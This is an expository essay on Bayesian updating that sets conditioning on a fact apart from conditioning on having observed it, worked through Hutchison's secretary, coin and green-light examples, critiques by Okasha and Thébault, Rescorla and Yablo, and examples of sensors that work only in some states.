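# Conditioning on a fact and conditioning on having observed it

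## The fact, the observation, and the process that connects them

Conditioning is the standard rule in probability theory for updating beliefs on evidence. A person who learns that E replaces the probability of each hypothesis with its probability given E. But people learn facts through some process, which may inform them of E in some states of the world and not in others. Someone who hears that E therefore learns both that E is true and that the news reached them, and the second sometimes matters more than the first.

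Hutchison (1999), in *What Are Conditional Probabilities Conditional Upon?*, gives an example in a footnote. During a severe flu epidemic, he is on his way to work and is 20% confident that both secretaries will be away. When he arrives, he finds a note telling him that one of them is away. His confidence that both are away drops sharply, because the other secretary is by far the most plausible author of the note. Taken alone, the fact that one is away should raise his confidence that both are, because it rules out the possibility that both have turned up.

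Hutchison supplies only the 20%. The other numbers here are invented, to make the arithmetic visible. Suppose that exactly one secretary is away with probability 0.5 and neither with probability 0.3. If exactly one is away, the other leaves a note with probability 0.8. If both are away, a note can come only from someone else, perhaps a porter who took a phone call, and the chance of that is 0.02. If both are in, nobody leaves a note. Over 1,000 such mornings the expected counts are these:

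| State of the office | Mornings | Mornings with a note |
|---|---|---|
| Both away | 200 | 4 |
| Exactly one away | 500 | 400 |
| Neither away | 300 | 0 |

At least one secretary is away on 700 mornings, and both are away on 200 of those. Learning only this fact raises the probability that both are away from 20% to 2/7, or about 29%. A note appears on 404 mornings, and both are away on only 4 of those, so seeing a note lowers the probability from 20% to 4/404, or about 1%. On the other 596 mornings there is no note, and both are away on 196 of those, so seeing no note raises the probability to about 33%.

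### Worlds, probabilities and the rule

A possible world is a description of how things might be, complete enough to settle every question at issue. If the only question is who is away, the office has three worlds. A proposition, such as "at least one secretary is away", is true in some worlds and false in others, so it can be treated as the set of worlds in which it is true. Each world has a probability, which is a non-negative number, and the probabilities of all the worlds add up to 1. The probability of a proposition is the sum of the probabilities of the worlds in its set. Many philosophers take these numbers to be degrees of belief, while others take them to be long-run frequencies. Grünwald and Halpern (2003) point out in *Updating Probabilities* that the problem with conditioning arises on both interpretations.

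The probability of a hypothesis H before some evidence comes in is its prior probability, P(H), and the probability afterwards is its posterior. The conditional probability of H given E is a ratio:

P(H|E) = P(H and E) / P(E)

P(H|E) is the share of E's probability that lies in worlds where H is also true, and it is defined only when P(E) is greater than zero. The rule of conditionalization tells someone who learns E, and nothing else relevant, to adopt P(H|E) as the new probability of H. *Bayesian Epistemology*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, breaks the rule into two steps. The person first sets the probability of every world in which E is false to zero, then multiplies the remaining probabilities by a common factor so that they add up to 1. In the office, learning that at least one secretary is away removes the 0.3 for "neither" and leaves 0.2 and 0.5. Dividing both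 by 0.7 gives 2/7 and 5/7.

The common factor keeps the two surviving worlds in their old ratio of 2 to 5. The entry's reason is that E is true in both worlds and so seems to support them equally. This reasoning is sound for E but not for the note, which is forty times as likely to appear in one of those worlds as in the other.

Rearranging the ratio gives Bayes' theorem, P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E). Yan, Mills and colleagues (2026), in *A note on conditional densities, Bayes' rule, and recent criticisms*, observe that people use the name "Bayes' rule" both for this formula and for the methodological principle that one should update by conditioning on one's observations. The formula is algebra and holds for any two propositions with positive probability, and the calculation that yields 2/7 is correct. But Hutchison would be mistaken to adopt 2/7 as his opinion after reading the note, because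 under the principle he should condition on what he observed, which was the note.

### E and E*

In this example, E is the fact that at least one secretary is away, E* is the proposition that the observer has observed, or been told, that E, and H is the hypothesis that both are away. In *Ignorability in Statistical and Probabilistic Inference*, Jaeger (2005) likewise distinguishes "U has occurred" from "U is observed" for any set of worlds U, and warns that ignoring the difference can produce flawed probabilities.

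The observation process is whatever determines which observation the observer makes in each state of the world. Hutchison contrasts it with the process that produces the state. In the office example, the flu determines who stays at home, and the habits of secretaries and porters determine what reaches the desk. Much of the literature calls the observation process a protocol. In *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions*, Shafer (1992) speaks of a "protocol for new information", a set of rules for what one will learn and when. He holds that conditioning on new information is strictly legitimate only if the probability model includes such a protocol.

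A model with one world for each of the three states of the office includes no protocol. It contains E, but no set of its worlds corresponds to E*, so nobody could use it to work out what the note shows. Grünwald and Halpern call such a model the naive space. They replace it with a larger one, the sophisticated space, whose elements are pairs of a world and an observation. For the office, the pairs are "both away, note" with probability 0.004, "both away, no note" with 0.196, "one away, note" with 0.4, "one away, no note" with 0.1 and "neither away, no note" with 0.3. E* is the set containing the first and third pairs, and P(H|E*) is 0.004/0.404. Naive conditioning is moving from P(H) to P(H|E) on observing E, without considering how the observation came about.

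The two conditional probabilities differ even more in an example about cattle disease. When Hutchison wrote, vets could diagnose BSE, or mad cow disease, only by a post-mortem. Many infected cows were alive and might live for a long time, so the probability that a cow would be alive the next day was well above zero given that it had BSE, but zero given that somebody knew it had BSE.

The two quantities also correspond to different bets. The probabilist Bruno de Finetti explained conditional probability through a bet that the parties call off if the condition turns out false. Hutchison points out that de Finetti does not say what happens when the condition is true but nobody finds out. Take a ticket that pays £1 if both secretaries are away. Its fair price is 29p if the bet stands on every morning when at least one is away, whether or not anyone in the office knows it, but 1p if the bet stands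 only on mornings with a note. A person at the desk deciding what to believe is in the same position as someone making the second bet.

Hutchison lets E* stand for whatever the observer actually registers, to avoid having to move again from E* to the observation of E*, and so on without end. If a signal lamp sometimes comes on unnoticed, the observer should condition on "the lamp came on and I noticed", which is true exactly when the observer registers it. No further step is needed, provided that observers can tell what they have observed.

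### Reliable and persistent processes

An observation process is reliable if it never indicates E when E is false, so that P(E*|not-E) = 0. It is persistent, in Hutchison's term, if it always reveals E when E is true, so that P(E*|E) = 1. A reliable medical test would give no false positives, and a persistent one would give no false negatives. The notes in the office are reliable, since nobody writes one when both secretaries are in. They are far from persistent, because the desk is empty on 296 of the 700 mornings when at least one secretary is away.

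Hutchison thinks that reliability is perhaps more common than persistence, and that persistence is a strong requirement that most everyday ways of finding things out do not meet. A sensor that works only in some states of the world lacks persistence, as does a colleague who mentions some absences and forgets others. When a process has both properties, E and E* are true in the same worlds (ignoring worlds of probability zero), so replacing one with the other does not change any calculation.

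### Is the rule wrong, or only misapplied?

Hutchison presents his argument as a refutation of the rule of conditionalization in its usual wording. Rescorla collects several versions of the rule in *On the Proper Formulation of Conditionalization*. Frank Ramsey's early version has the observer condition on "the fact observed", and E sounds like that fact in the office example. James Joyce's version applies when a proposition's certain truth is "the only new information she acquires", and John Earman's requires conditioning on the strongest proposition learned. A defender of the rule can use Joyce's or Earman's wording to reply that Hutchison learned that there was a note, which is stronger than the fact it reports, so E was never the whole of his evidence and the rule never required him to condition on it.

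Hutchison anticipates this defence. He argues that if the observer already fully understood the observation process, the only relevant thing left to learn is E. This does not seem to answer the defence, because somebody may know exactly how notes come to be written and still not know, until he looks at the desk, that there is one this morning. What he learns by looking is E*. On a careful reading, then, the rule survives, and Hutchison concedes that many readers will think his replacement, P(H|E*), is what the rule meant all along. Kotzen similarly reports in *Selection Biases in Likelihood Arguments* that most philosophers accept that one should update on one's complete evidence, often including background information about how it was collected, but disagree about how to do this in practice.

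Hutchison's better argument is that people who accept the careful reading still slip into the other one. His main exhibit concerns predictions. *Bayesian Epistemology* sets out a principle on which a scientist who deduces E from a hypothesis H, tests for E without knowing how the test will go, and obtains E ought to become more confident in H. The usual proof is short. If H entails E, then P(E|H) = 1, so P(H|E) = P(H)/P(E), which cannot be smaller than P(H). Hutchison finds this reasoning in Colin Howson and Peter Urbach's textbook *Scientific Reasoning* and objects that H entails E without entailing E*. Put E* into Bayes' theorem and the result is

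P(H|E*) = P(E*|H) × P(H) / P(E*)

which is below the prior whenever P(E*|H) is less than P(E*). The note is a case of it. That both secretaries are away does entail that at least one is, but the chance of a note if both are away is 0.02 against 0.404 overall. The objection defeats the claim that observing a consequence of a hypothesis always supports it. It does much less damage to the principle about experiments, since a scientist usually designs a test so that it will report E if E is true.

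### Correcting for the process

For a reliable process there is an exact relation between the naive answer and the right one. It begins with the ratio for E*:

P(H|E*) = P(H and E*) / P(E*)

Because the process is reliable, E is true whenever E* is, apart from worlds of probability zero. Adding E to the numerator and the denominator therefore changes nothing:

P(H|E*) = P(H and E and E*) / P(E and E*)

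The definition of conditional probability allows each of these to be written as a product. The numerator is P(E) × P(H|E) × P(E*|H and E), and the denominator is P(E) × P(E*|E). P(E) cancels, which leaves

**P(H|E*) = P(H|E) × P(E*|H and E) / P(E*|E)**

(If H and E cannot both be true, P(E*|H and E) is undefined, but P(H|E*) is then simply zero.)

So the right answer is the naive answer times a correction factor. The factor is the chance of observing E when E and H are both true, divided by the chance of observing E when E is true, whether or not H is. It measures how much easier or harder H makes E to observe. In the office, the chance of a note is 0.02 if both secretaries are away and 404/700, about 0.577, if at least one is. The factor is therefore about 0.035, and multiplying it by 2/7 gives about 1%.

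The calculation is easier in odds, the probability that H is true divided by the probability that it is false. The odds on H given E* are the odds on H given E, multiplied by P(E*|H and E) / P(E*|not-H and E). For the note, this gives 2/5 times 1/40, or 1 to 100. Only the ratio of the two chances of observation matters. If the secretaries and the porter all became half as diligent, notes would be rarer, but the odds on H given a note would stay the same. Those odds would change if only the porter became more diligent. If the chance of a note when both are away were 0.5, finding one would leave the probability of H at 20%, where it started. If the chance were 0.8, the same as when one is away, the probability would rise to 2/7. *Discrimination-Conduciveness and Observation Selection Effects* builds a general account on this sort of dependence. It defines an observation selection effect by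 the way a change in the observation process alters how well possible observations discriminate between hypotheses.

When the process is persistent, the factor is 1. The observer is certain to observe E if E is true, whether or not H is also true, so the numerator and denominator are both 1 and P(H|E*) equals P(H|E). If the porter checked every desk each morning and left a note whenever anyone was missing, Hutchison could read the note and conclude that the probability is 2/7.

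Persistence is more than the result needs. The factor is also 1 whenever P(E*|H and E) = P(E*|E), that is, whenever H makes no difference to whether a true E gets through. A porter who checks the desks only on mornings when a coin lands heads, and leaves the only notes, misses half of all absences. Both chances are then 0.5, they cancel, and the answer is again 2/7. (Statisticians have a condition, coarsening at random, that guarantees this for every hypothesis at once, by requiring the observation to be equally likely in every world compatible with it.)

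*Bayesian Epistemology* introduces its principle with an example of this kind. In 1919 Arthur Eddington's two expeditions observed a solar eclipse and found that the Sun deflects light, as Einstein had predicted. Cloud could have hidden the eclipse, so the process was not persistent. But the chance of cloud does not depend on whether general relativity is true, so a physicist could condition on the deflection itself and ignore the weather. To do so, the physicist has to know that the two are independent, which cannot be learned from the deflection. Hutchison likewise concludes that whenever the factor is 1, P(H|E) is the right posterior, but only someone who knows enough about how the evidence arrived is entitled to use it.

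## One fact, five observation processes, five answers

Hutchison's main argument uses an urn of eight coins: two have heads on both sides, two have tails on both sides, and four are ordinary. A scrutineer called Eve draws one at random and takes it behind a screen. She chooses which face to show by a rule she announced beforehand, then brings the coin out flat on a saucer for an observer called Adam. Adam wants to know whether the coin has two heads. H is the hypothesis that it does, E is the fact that it has at least one head, and E* is the proposition that Eve has revealed a head to him.

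Before Adam sees anything, P(H) is 2/8 and P(E) is 6/8. Naive conditioning therefore gives him 1/3 whenever he sees a head, whatever rule Eve follows. Hutchison lists five rules with five different answers. In 800 draws, Eve should get about 200 two-headed coins and 400 ordinary ones, which gives these counts:

| Eve's rule | Two-headed coins on which she reveals a head | Ordinary coins on which she reveals a head | Probability of two heads |
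|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal a head only if she cannot reveal a tail | 200 | 0 | 100% |
| Toss the coin, if it is unbiased, and reveal the upper face | 200 | 200 | 50% |
| Reveal a head whenever she can | 200 | 400 | 33.3% |
| Follow the green-light procedure described below | 50 | 200 | 20% |
| Reveal a head only if the coin also has a tail | 0 | 400 | 0% |

Under the last two rules, Eve must sometimes reveal nothing. E is the same fact in every row, with the same prior probability. All five processes are reliable, because Eve never reveals a head that is not there. Only the third is persistent, and the naive answer is right only for that process.

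The second row also depends on the bias of the ordinary coins. Suppose they land heads only one time in four. Eve then reveals a head on 100 of the 400 ordinary coins, and the probability of two heads given a head becomes 200/300, or 2/3. The bias doesn't affect which coin she draws, so it cannot change P(H), P(E) or P(H|E).

### The green light and the bet

The 20% row comes from a version with families instead of coins. A scrutineer picks a two-child family at random. The chances of two boys, one boy and no boys are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, the same as for two heads, one head and no heads in the urn. She then tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, she does nothing more. If it lands heads, she inspects the family, and turns on a red light if there are no boys and a green light if there is exactly one. If there are two boys, she tosses again and turns on the green light only if she gets another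 head.

Here H is the hypothesis that there are two boys, E is the fact that there is at least one, and E* is the green light. The two probabilities that an observer needs are:

P(E*) = 1/2 × (1/4 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1) = 5/16

P(H and E*) = 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/16

Dividing the second by the first gives 1/5. The first toss halves both numbers, so it doesn't affect the answer. The second toss changes the answer because it halves the chance of a green light only for families with two boys.

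Hutchison then turns the difference between 1/3 and 1/5 into a bet. The scrutineer truthfully tells an observer that a green light always means at least one boy, but doesn't explain how she operates the light. Each time it turns green, he pays her $1, and she pays him $4 if the family has two boys. An observer who conditions on E expects to win a third of the time, so he would consider a $3 prize fair and a $4 prize generous. In 1,600 families, the light turns green about 500 times. He pays $500 and expects to collect about $667, but only 100 of those families have two boys, so he collects $400 and loses $100 overall.

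An ignorant bettor can always lose to a well-informed one, but an observer who knows exactly how the light works and still conditions on E does even worse. Before the scrutineer picks a family, the observer will sell a ticket for 20 cents that pays $1 if there are two boys, with the sale void unless the light turns green. Once it does, he values the same ticket at 33 cents and will pay that to buy it back. He has then lost 13 cents whether or not the family has two boys.

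A message can be evidence for a hypothesis even when its content is irrelevant to it. Hutchison supposes that four of the eight coins are bronze: one two-headed, one two-tailed and two ordinary. A quarter of the bronze coins have two heads, as do a quarter of all the coins, so the fact that the coin is bronze should leave Adam's probability for H at 25%. But if Eve mentions bronze only when the coin is both bronze and two-headed, hearing the word makes him certain of H. He could be just as certain if she had agreed to say that two plus two is five whenever the coin had two heads. Naive conditioning cannot handle that message, because it would condition on two plus two being five, which has probability zero.

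### The objection from total evidence

As with the note in the office, a defender of the usual rule can reply that E was never the whole of the evidence. Whenever someone observes something, he also learns something about himself, such as that his eyes were open. Hutchison admits that he has no compelling answer to a defender who relies on facts like this, but he points out that E would then never be anyone's total evidence, and nobody could ever apply the rule.

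Okasha and Thébault give a better answer in *Is there a Bayesian justification of hypothetico-deductive inference?* They consider a theory T that entails a prediction e, and a scientist who learns e together with another fact X. If X is independent of both T and e, then P(T|e and X) equals P(T|e), and the scientist can ignore X. A fire alarm that goes off while a physicist reads a dial meets both conditions. The face on Eve's saucer does not, because a two-headed coin shows a head every time she tosses it, while a coin drawn at random does so only half the time.

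The objection is more serious when it concerns the observation process, so Hutchison has Eve announce her rule before the draw. Hutchison argues that because Adam already knows the procedure, when Eve uncovers the coin he learns only that it is either two-headed or ordinary. That is E, and the usual rule gives 1/3.

This argument fails in two of the five rows, even if the three kinds of coin are the only possibilities. If Eve reveals a head only when she cannot reveal a tail, Adam can deduce from a head that the coin is two-headed. H is then the strongest thing he has learned about the coin, and conditioning on it gives 100%. Under the last rule, he can deduce that the coin is ordinary, and conditioning on that gives 0%.

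The fair toss is a better case for Hutchison. Seeing a head rules out only the two-tailed coins, so E really is the strongest thing Adam has learned about the coin. But conditioning on E gives 1/3, and the correct answer is 1/2. To get 1/2, he needs a model that includes the face showing as well as the coin. This model has four possibilities, each with probability 1/4: "two-headed, head showing", "ordinary, head showing", "ordinary, tail showing" and "two-tailed, tail showing". Seeing a head leaves the first two, which are equally likely.

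Adam learns something from the face on show, as Hutchison did from the note, and Okasha and Thébault explain why Adam must condition on it. They treat conditioning on the strongest proposition learned as part of the definition of updating, not just as good advice. A person who learns X but conditions on a weaker proposition Y gives X both probability 1, because he has learned it, and probability P(X|Y), which is normally less than 1. If Adam conditions only on E, that the coin has at least one head, he gives probability 2/3 to the toss showing a head, even though he can see the head on the saucer.

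Hutchison also argues that the principle of total evidence is false. Suppose Adam learns E and, a moment later, learns that Eve's rule was to reveal a head whenever she could. He has now learned two relevant things, yet P(H|E) is the right answer. A defender of the principle can accept this, because the principle is about what to condition on, and conditioning on less will sometimes give the same number. But Hutchison's example does count against the common wording in which E is the only new thing learned. Unless Adam already knew how Eve would choose, learning only E would give him no good reason to adopt 1/3.

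Little of the mathematics is still in dispute. Hutchison ends by treating the draw and the signal as two stages of one process and applying the ordinary ratio P(X|S) = P(X and S)/P(S), where S is the signal. He calls the formula's resemblance to the usual rule superficial because the symbols have different meanings. The remaining disagreement is over what authors mean by "learning that E", and it is only about wording unless someone uses the wrong meaning to reach a conclusion.

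### True predictions that lower confidence

Hutchison thinks that Howson and Urbach did this when they concluded that a true prediction always raises the probability of the theory that entails it. In the coin example, the hypothesis that the coin has two heads entails that it has at least one, and this prediction is true whenever Eve reveals a head. Adam starts with 25% confidence in the hypothesis. His confidence rises under the first three rules in the table, but it falls to 20% under the green-light procedure and to zero under the last rule. Hutchison calls the slip of using E where E* belongs "propositional mesmerization", a name borrowed from an earlier paper by Korb.

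Okasha and Thébault find similar claims in a later edition of Howson and Urbach's book and in works by Earman and Strevens. Their own objection, which develops a remark by Bas van Fraassen, is that what a scientist learns from an experiment is often stronger than what the theory entails, and the extra information may count against the theory. This objection does not depend on how the evidence reached the scientist.

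They illustrate this with five guests at a dinner party, each of whom has left a hat by the door. The theory is that everyone will go home with somebody else's hat. If all 120 ways of handing out the hats are equally likely, the theory's probability is 44/120, or about 37%. An observer who learns only that the first four guests have taken the wrong hats should raise this to 44/53, or about 83%. If he instead learns that the first two guests have swapped hats, and so have the next two, the prediction about the first four is still true, but the theory is false because the only hat left for the fifth guest is his own.

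Okasha and Thébault's historical example is the Michelson-Morley experiment of 1887. The ether theory of the time predicted that light had a constant speed relative to the ether. They read the experiment as showing that this was correct, but that light also had a constant speed relative to the moving Earth. So a prediction of the theory was true, but many scientists took the result as strong evidence against the theory.

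These cases also weaken the defence that scientists design their tests to report E whenever E is true. The observer at the door misses nothing, and the problem arises because he sees more than the theory entails. In other cases the extra information does no harm. Theory and earlier experiments implied that the Higgs boson would have a mass between 115 and 141 GeV (a unit of particle mass), and in 2012 physicists at the Large Hadron Collider found that its mass was between 125 and 127 GeV. They could treat this simply as the success of the prediction if neither they nor the theory favoured any part of the predicted range over another part of the same width. Okasha and Thébault doubt that conditions of this kind hold very widely, and conclude that philosophers have overstated the Bayesian justification.

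So the dispute is not entirely verbal. Howson and Urbach's result is a theorem if E is everything the scientist learned. But philosophers have presented it as a justification for a very common pattern of scientific reasoning in which E is often only part of what the scientist learned.

### Rescorla's causal condition

Rescorla also finds the usual wordings of the rule inadequate, because they leave out what causes a person's beliefs to change. Suppose someone sees a vase in dim light. Beforehand, the observer gave blue and green a probability of 1/4 each. Afterwards, the observer is certain that the vase is blue or green, and 99% sure that it is green. Let A be a proposition that has a probability of 1/2 if the vase is green and zero otherwise. Conditioning on "blue or green" gives A a probability of 1/4, which is too low for someone so confident of green. Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule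 for such cases that averages the old probabilities of A given each colour, weighted by the new probabilities of the colours. This gives A a probability of 0.99 × 1/2, or 0.495.

Rescorla would restrict conditioning on E to cases where becoming certain of E causes all the other changes in belief. The observer of the vase does not meet this condition, because the look of the vase also shifted probability from blue to green. Adam does not meet it either when Eve tosses the coin. If he updates correctly, the odds of a two-headed coin against an ordinary one go from 1:2 to 1:1, and his certainty that the coin has at least one head cannot explain that change.

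But the condition does not exclude the man who loses money on the green light. Suppose he has opinions only about the family, and the light affects them only by making him certain that there is at least one boy. Rescorla's rule then requires him to adopt 1/3. Rescorla would presumably accept this, since he intends the rule to govern how other beliefs should follow from a new certainty, whatever its source, even if someone becomes certain of E by taking a pill. Some other principle would have to explain why the man should have had opinions about the light as well.

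### Yablo's proposal

Hutchison keeps the ratio but changes the evidence from E to E*, while Yablo (2026), in *Fine-Grained Evidence*, keeps E as the evidence and changes the rule. Ordinary conditioning is rigid, meaning that learning E doesn't change any probability given E. Yablo thinks these probabilities should sometimes change, because a person who learns that E is true may also get some idea of how it is true.

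In his example, Al, Betty and Cleo each toss a fair coin, and an observer has bet that all three will land heads. The observer then learns that at least one of Al's and Betty's coins landed heads. Yablo describes three ways in which this might happen:

| How the observer learns it | Al's and Betty's both heads | All three heads |
|---|---|---|
| A curtain closes before the coins land, and a sign announces that at least one landed heads | 1/3 | 1/6 |
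| The observer sees the left-hand coin land heads, but cannot tell whose it is, and the other stays hidden | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| The observer sees a coin showing heads, the curtain closes and reopens, and he again sees a coin showing heads, which may or may not be the same one | 3/4 | 3/8 |

The last row assumes an even chance that he saw the same coin twice. Conditioning on E gives the numbers in the first row every time. Yablo calls E "inert" when each more specific possibility keeps its old share of E's probability, as it does when the news comes from the sign. Otherwise E is "active".

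His rule for active evidence is an average like Jeffrey's, taken over the things the observation may have shown. For each of these, the observer takes the old probability of H given that the observation showed exactly that, and weights it by the new probability that it did. In the second row, the observer may have seen Al's coin or Betty's, with probability 1/2 each. The probability that both landed heads is 1/2 in either case, so the average is also 1/2.

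Yablo expects the reply that the circumstances of the sighting are part of the evidence. He answers that a full description of them would be bafflingly complex, and that nobody could say in advance how probable H is given each such description. Hutchison had answered a similar worry of Jeffrey's by pointing out that there is still a proposition that an experience occurred, even when nobody can describe the experience. This does not fully answer Yablo, because the observer also needs to know how likely the experience was under each hypothesis.

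In the coin example, however, a short description is enough. For the second row it is "the left-hand coin landed heads", and conditioning on that gives 1/2. The third row shows what can go wrong without such a calculation. Yablo has the observer judge which coins he saw from how they looked and how much time passed between the two views. Suppose these clues make it equally likely that he saw one coin twice or two different coins. The probability of seeing heads both times is 1/2 if he saw one coin and 1/4 if he saw two, so seeing heads twice is evidence that he saw only one. The probability that he saw one coin rises to 2/3, and the probability that both coins landed heads is 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3.

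So the 3/4 in the table is correct only if the chance is still even after the observer has allowed for seeing heads both times. Yablo's rule gives the right answer when the observer supplies the right weights, but he has to condition on what he saw to find them. Yablo himself holds that an update rule should not depend on numbers that can only be found by updating.

The proposal implies that two sentences can be true in exactly the same worlds and still differ as evidence. In an example Yablo takes from Stephan Krämer, a doctor reports that an ankle is sprained, or sprained and broken. The report is true in exactly the worlds where the ankle is sprained. If a sprain and a break were independent and each had a probability of 1/2, conditioning on the fact that the ankle is sprained leaves the probability of a break at 1/2. Yablo's rule raises it to 3/4 if there is an even chance that the doctor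 found both injuries.

Conditioning on E*, the fact that the doctor chose those words, also raises the probability of a break to 3/4 if a doctor is three times as likely to choose them when a sprained ankle is also broken as when it is not. Yablo rejects this approach as a return to positivism, but it explains the rise while allowing sentences that are true in the same worlds to be equally good evidence. It also explains why, as Yablo agrees, the probability would stay at 1/2 if the speaker had found only a sprain and picked the rest of the sentence arbitrarily from a long list.

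## Sensing actions that work only in some states

Eve and the secretaries choose what an observer learns, but an observation process can be as selective without anyone choosing. A sensing action is an action someone takes to learn about the world, such as looking, testing or asking. Many sensing actions work only in some states. For example, a camera needs light, and a phone call needs somebody to answer it. The context of a sensing action is the set of features of the world that its success depends on. When the action succeeds, the observer also learns something about the context, which someone who conditions only on the reported fact will miss.

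Bacchus, Halpern and Levesque give an example in *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus*. There may be a book in a room, and the light may be on. An agent considers the four combinations equally likely, then uses a sensing action that detects the book only if the light is on. If the agent detects the book, the light must be on. But the probability that the light is on, given that there is a book in the room, is still 1/2.

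### A leak that shorts the lamp

The book has no effect on the light. The mistake is larger when a fact tends to prevent its own observation.

Suppose that a cellar has a leak on 20% of evenings. Water tends to short the lamp, so the lamp is on with probability 0.25 if there is a leak and 0.75 if there is not. A caretaker upstairs has a camera that shows a leak only if the lamp is on. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the camera then shows every leak, and that it never shows one that isn't there. Over 100 evenings, the expected counts are these:

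| State of the cellar | Evenings | Picture |
|---|---|---|
| Leak, lamp on | 5 | A leak |
| Leak, lamp off | 15 | Darkness |
| No leak, lamp on | 60 | A dry floor |
| No leak, lamp off | 20 | Darkness |

One evening the caretaker looks at the picture and sees a leak. E is the fact that there is a leak, E* is the fact that she has seen one, and H is the hypothesis that the lamp is on. Before she looks, P(H) is 0.65. There is a leak on 20 evenings and the lamp is on for 5 of them, so P(H|E) is 0.25. If she conditions on E, she becomes 75% confident that the lamp is off, although she could not have seen the leak unless it was on. The camera shows a leak on only 5 evenings, and the lamp is on for all of them, so P(H|E*) is 1. Multiplying P(H|E) by the correction factor, 1/0.25 or 4, gives the same result. In the book's example, naive conditioning leaves the probability of the light unchanged,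 but here it lowers the probability from 0.65 to 0.25 when it should raise it to 1.

Both calculations make the caretaker certain of the leak, so she may not notice the mistake if the leak is all she cares about. But the mistake also affects every other belief connected with the lamp. Suppose that half of all leaks come through the ceiling and half through the floor. The lamp survives 10% of ceiling leaks and 40% of floor leaks, an average of 25%. If she conditions on E, she thinks a ceiling leak and a floor leak are equally likely. But in 1,000 evenings the camera shows about 10 ceiling leaks and 40 floor leaks, so the probability that a leak she can see came through the ceiling is 1/5.

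If leaks had no effect on the lamp, conditioning on E would give her the right answer about where the water came from but the wrong one about the lamp. For example, if the lamp was on 65% of the time, with or without a leak, the probability that it was on would be 65% given E and 100% given E*. So even when a fact is independent of its context, conditioning on the fact alone can give the wrong probability for the context.

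The caretaker can remove the error by describing what she observed as "a leak with the lamp on". Only the first row of the table fits that description, and conditioning on it correctly makes the lamp certain to be on and the probability of a ceiling leak 1/5. This works because the camera shows a leak in exactly those worlds where there is a leak and the lamp is on, so the fuller description picks out the same set of worlds as E*. The description has to include everything that success depends on. If the camera showed large leaks but missed small ones, "a leak with the lamp on" would still be too weak, and she would tend to underestimate the size of the leak.

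### When no leak appears

Most evenings the caretaker sees no leak, and what she should conclude depends on how much she can tell about the failure. Suppose first that she does not look at the picture, but a program alerts her whenever a leak appears on it. She gets no alert on 95 evenings out of 100. There is a leak on 15 of those, so when she gets no alert, the probability of a leak is 15/95, or 3/19, which is about 16%. She should neither conclude that the cellar is dry nor stay at 20% on the grounds that she has observed nothing. The probability falls so little because the chance of getting no alert is 0.75 with a leak and 1 without one, which moves the odds on a leak from 1:4 to 3:16.

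Now suppose that she looks at the picture and can tell darkness from a dry floor. Seeing a dry floor rules out a leak. The picture is dark on 35 evenings, and there is a leak on 15 of them, so darkness raises the probability of a leak to 3/7, or about 43%. Darkness is three times as likely with a leak as without one, so it raises the odds of a leak from 1:4 to 3:4. If leaks did not affect the lamp, darkness would leave the probability at 20%.

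The figure of 3/19 is the average of what she would have concluded from the picture on the evenings without an alert: zero on 60 of them and 3/7 on the other 35. Each figure is right for someone with that much information. As with the sighting, it is safest to include the lamp in the description. Silence means that there is no leak, the lamp is not working, or both, which fits the last three rows of the table. Darkness fits only the second and fourth.

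Silence is much stronger evidence when a sensor works equally well everywhere. In a worked example in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026), the prior probability that there is coffee at an agent's location is 2/108, or about 1.9%. The coffee sensor is right 99% of the time, whether or not there is any coffee. If it fires, the probability of coffee is still only 65%, because coffee is so rare. If it does not fire, the probability falls to about 0.02%, roughly a hundredth of the prior. The cellar camera never gives a false alarm, but its silence lowers the probability of a leak by only about a fifth.

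A designer can also choose the states in which a sensor works so that getting no reading is informative. *Scaling Observation-aware Planning in Uncertain Domains* (2026) treats this as an optimisation problem, with a separate location sensor for each state and a limit on how many the designer can switch on. In one example with four sensors and a limit of two, the best choice reveals whether the agent is to the left or the right of its goal. The two locations without a working sensor must therefore be on the same side, so that an agent that gets no reading knows which side it is on.

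Some systems record a failed observation as a separate result. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a rover that maintains equipment at an uncrewed Moon base. After each action, the rover checks every intended effect and marks it as verified, refuted or unverified. It needs the third verdict because its camera sometimes has no view of the work area, and a yes-or-no verdict would then produce false confirmations or refutations. The rover treats the value of an unverified effect as undecided, even if that value was known before the action.

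This stops the rover from taking darkness for dryness, but "undecided" has no probability attached. A caretaker who recorded a dark picture this way would miss the rise from 20% to 43%. The loss matters less for the rover, which must verify every precondition before taking an irreversible step, such as removing a module from a live power unit. In 21,000 simulated trials with sound observations, Huang and colleagues' method never led to a hazardous step, while a rule of acting on unverified assumptions did so in 7% of trials. These results support checking before irreversible steps, but they do not show that the rover makes full use of the information from a failed check.

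### Facts that cannot be observed while they hold

On 15 evenings out of 100, there is a leak while the lamp is off, and the camera cannot show it in the dark. The proposition "there is a leak and the lamp is off" is true on those evenings, but the caretaker can never see that it is true.

In an extreme version, every leak shorts the lamp. The camera then never shows a leak, so P(E*) is zero and P(H|E*) is undefined, although P(H|E) still has a value. The caretaker never receives an alert, so her probability stays at 20%, but she can still learn from looking at the picture. A dry floor rules out a leak, as before, and a dark picture raises the probability to 1/2, because 20 of the 40 dark evenings now have a leak.

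Hutchison's example of a cow with BSE is a case like this, because vets could diagnose BSE only after a cow had died. Many living cows had BSE, but no vet could establish that a particular living cow had it. Hutchison calls a probability ontic if it is conditional on the cow having the disease, and epistemic if it is conditional on somebody having found out that it does. Someone estimating how many infected cows in a herd will survive the week needs the ontic probability, while a vet with a positive test result needs the epistemic one.

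Hutchison also cites an example by the philosopher Richmond Thomason, reported by van Fraassen, of a deception that the victim would never discover. *New surprises for the Ramsey test* (Willer 2010) discusses a version in which someone says "If Sally is deceiving, I do not believe it". Suppose the speaker thinks that Sally would successfully hide a deception 99 times out of 100. The probability that he does not believe she is deceiving him is 99% given that she is, but zero given that he has found out. David Lewis had a similar example: "If Reagan works for the KGB, I'll never believe it."

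These sentences are a problem for the Ramsey test, a popular account of how people assess conditionals. On this account, someone assesses "if A, then B" by adding A to his beliefs and checking whether B then holds. If the speaker adds "Sally is deceiving me" to his beliefs, "I do not believe it" becomes false, yet his remark makes sense. Willer concludes that supposing something is not the same as adopting a possible state of full belief in it. This matches the difference between E and E*, since the speaker supposes that Sally is deceiving him, not that he has found out.

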